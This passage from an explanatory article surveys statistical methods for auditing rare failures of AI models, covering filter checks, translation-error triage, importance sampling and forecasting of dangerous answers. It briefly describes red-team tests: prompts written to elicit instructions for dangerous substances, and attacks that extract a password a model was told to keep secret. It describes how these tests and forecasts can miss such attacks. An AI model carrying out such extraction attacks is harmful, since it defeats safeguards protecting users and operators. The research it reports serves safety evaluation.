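Checking the filter with planted failures takes less work but is less certain. If the filter catches 160 of 200 planted failures, its detection rate is probably between 74% and 85%. If people then read all 10,000 flagged answers and confirm 80 real failures, the total number of real failures is probably between 94 and 108. This range is much narrower than the one from random checks, but it is right only if the filter catches real failures as often as planted ones. It makes sense to do both checks, because a failure in the random check would suggest that the planted ones were too easy to catch.

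### A triage study of 46,479 translations

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) applied a similar design to real translations. Three AI models translated 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Few people can check such translations, so the aim was to identify those that most needed an expert's attention.

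Metzger ranked all 46,479 translations by a rough risk score. A translation scored higher if its Pali source was unusually worded, if it differed from the other two models' versions, or if its meaning seemed far from the original. Metzger then took 500 from each of six risk levels. Three stronger AI models judged them with the help of a published human translation, and a majority vote decided whether each had a major error. The last column shows each group's error rate multiplied by its size.

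| Risk level | Translations | Judged | Share with a major error | Estimated translations with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 1.8% | 167 |

The judges found major errors in 6.9% of the 3,000 translations, which overstates the rate in the full collection because the riskiest 500 make up a sixth of the sample but only about 1% of the collection. Weighting each group by its share of the collection gives an estimated rate of 2.9%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 3.5%.

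The table also shows that reading only the riskiest outputs would miss most of the errors. The top 500 had by far the highest error rate but only about 10% of the estimated errors. The bottom fifth, which looked safest, probably contained more errors than the top 500.

Asking three AI models to score each translation from 0 to 100, without seeing the human version, produced a better ranking. The worst-scoring 10% of the 3,000 translations contained 81.6% of the major errors, according to the judges' labels. That figure is probably too high, because the same three models did both the scoring and the judging. When weaker models did the scoring, it fell to 61.4%.

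Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also personally labelled 500 of the translations and found major errors in 91. Of the 50 translations with the worst scores (10% of the set), 43 had major errors. Those 43 make up only 47.3% of the 91, but even a perfect ranking could have caught only 55% in 50 translations. The lower share therefore gives little reason to think that the scores work badly.

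The 500 translations can't show how common major errors are either. Metzger chose most of them because they were informative, such as those the AI models disagreed about, and used them only to test the AI labels. Of the 117 errors the judges called major in this set, Metzger agreed with 85 and considered the other 32 minor or not errors, so the true rate of major errors in the full collection may be lower than 2.9%. The study also doesn't show how well the method works for much rarer failures, for which each group would need a far larger sample.

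### Sampling where failures are likely

If an auditor can generate new test questions, there is no need to wait for rare ones to turn up. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that takes about 10 million random questions. Their alternative begins with a small search for the kinds of question that cause failures. The main test then uses many more of these questions, and the estimate corrects for it:

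estimated failure rate = average of (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) × (normal chance of the question ÷ its chance in the test)

Suppose the fraction 2/7 appears in 1% of ordinary questions but in half of the test questions. Each failure on such a question then counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. In the best case, oversampling and weighting in this way required 1/156 as many answers as random sampling for the same precision.

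The formula requires knowing how likely each question is to come up in normal use. That is easy to calculate for a mathematics problem whose numbers can be swapped, but nobody knows it for every question people might ask a chatbot. If the search misses a type of failure, the main test may also contain too few examples to reveal it. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing in ordinary questions.

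Another approach changes the model instead of the questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its answers to a question, and weight them by how likely the original model was to give them. About 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. Each estimate applies to only one question, and the auditor needs access to the model's internals.

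*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. A program assembles random prompts, keeps those that get the worst responses, varies them to find others with responses at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But these probabilities apply to the program's artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. They are more suitable for comparing models under the same conditions.

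These methods can also fail without any obvious sign. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) checked several estimators against known probabilities. Some estimates fell to zero, while one method that avoided zeros overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. An auditor should first test any such method on a failure common enough to count directly.

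### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are missing from the sample altogether. A model that answers a question safely once may still have a small chance of answering it dangerously. They measure this chance, *p*, for each question in a sample, either by collecting many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. They then convert it into a score:

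score = −ln(−ln p)

The scores of the riskiest questions tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The scores are −2.44 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions adds about 0.22. Extending the line gives a score of −1.77 for 100,000 questions, or a chance of about 0.3%, and a chance of about 0.9% for a million. The auditor can make this forecast even if every answer in the sample was safe.

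The team tested the method on older Claude models, using questions that another AI model wrote to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The team never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the larger sets contained the same kinds of questions as the samples.

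A later test, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), went worse. It used real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it was for a set with only about eight times as many prompts as the sample.

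They explain how a rare kind of prompt can make a forecast fail. In another of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the sample described only the ordinary prompts, so it could not predict what the attacks would do. Forecasts can also fail without a separate kind of prompt, if the highest risks rise faster than a straight line predicts.

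Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model until the forecasts are accurate, which worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model, but can use a high forecast as a reason to investigate before release. A low forecast is much weaker evidence, because the prompts that would have raised it may be missing from the sample.
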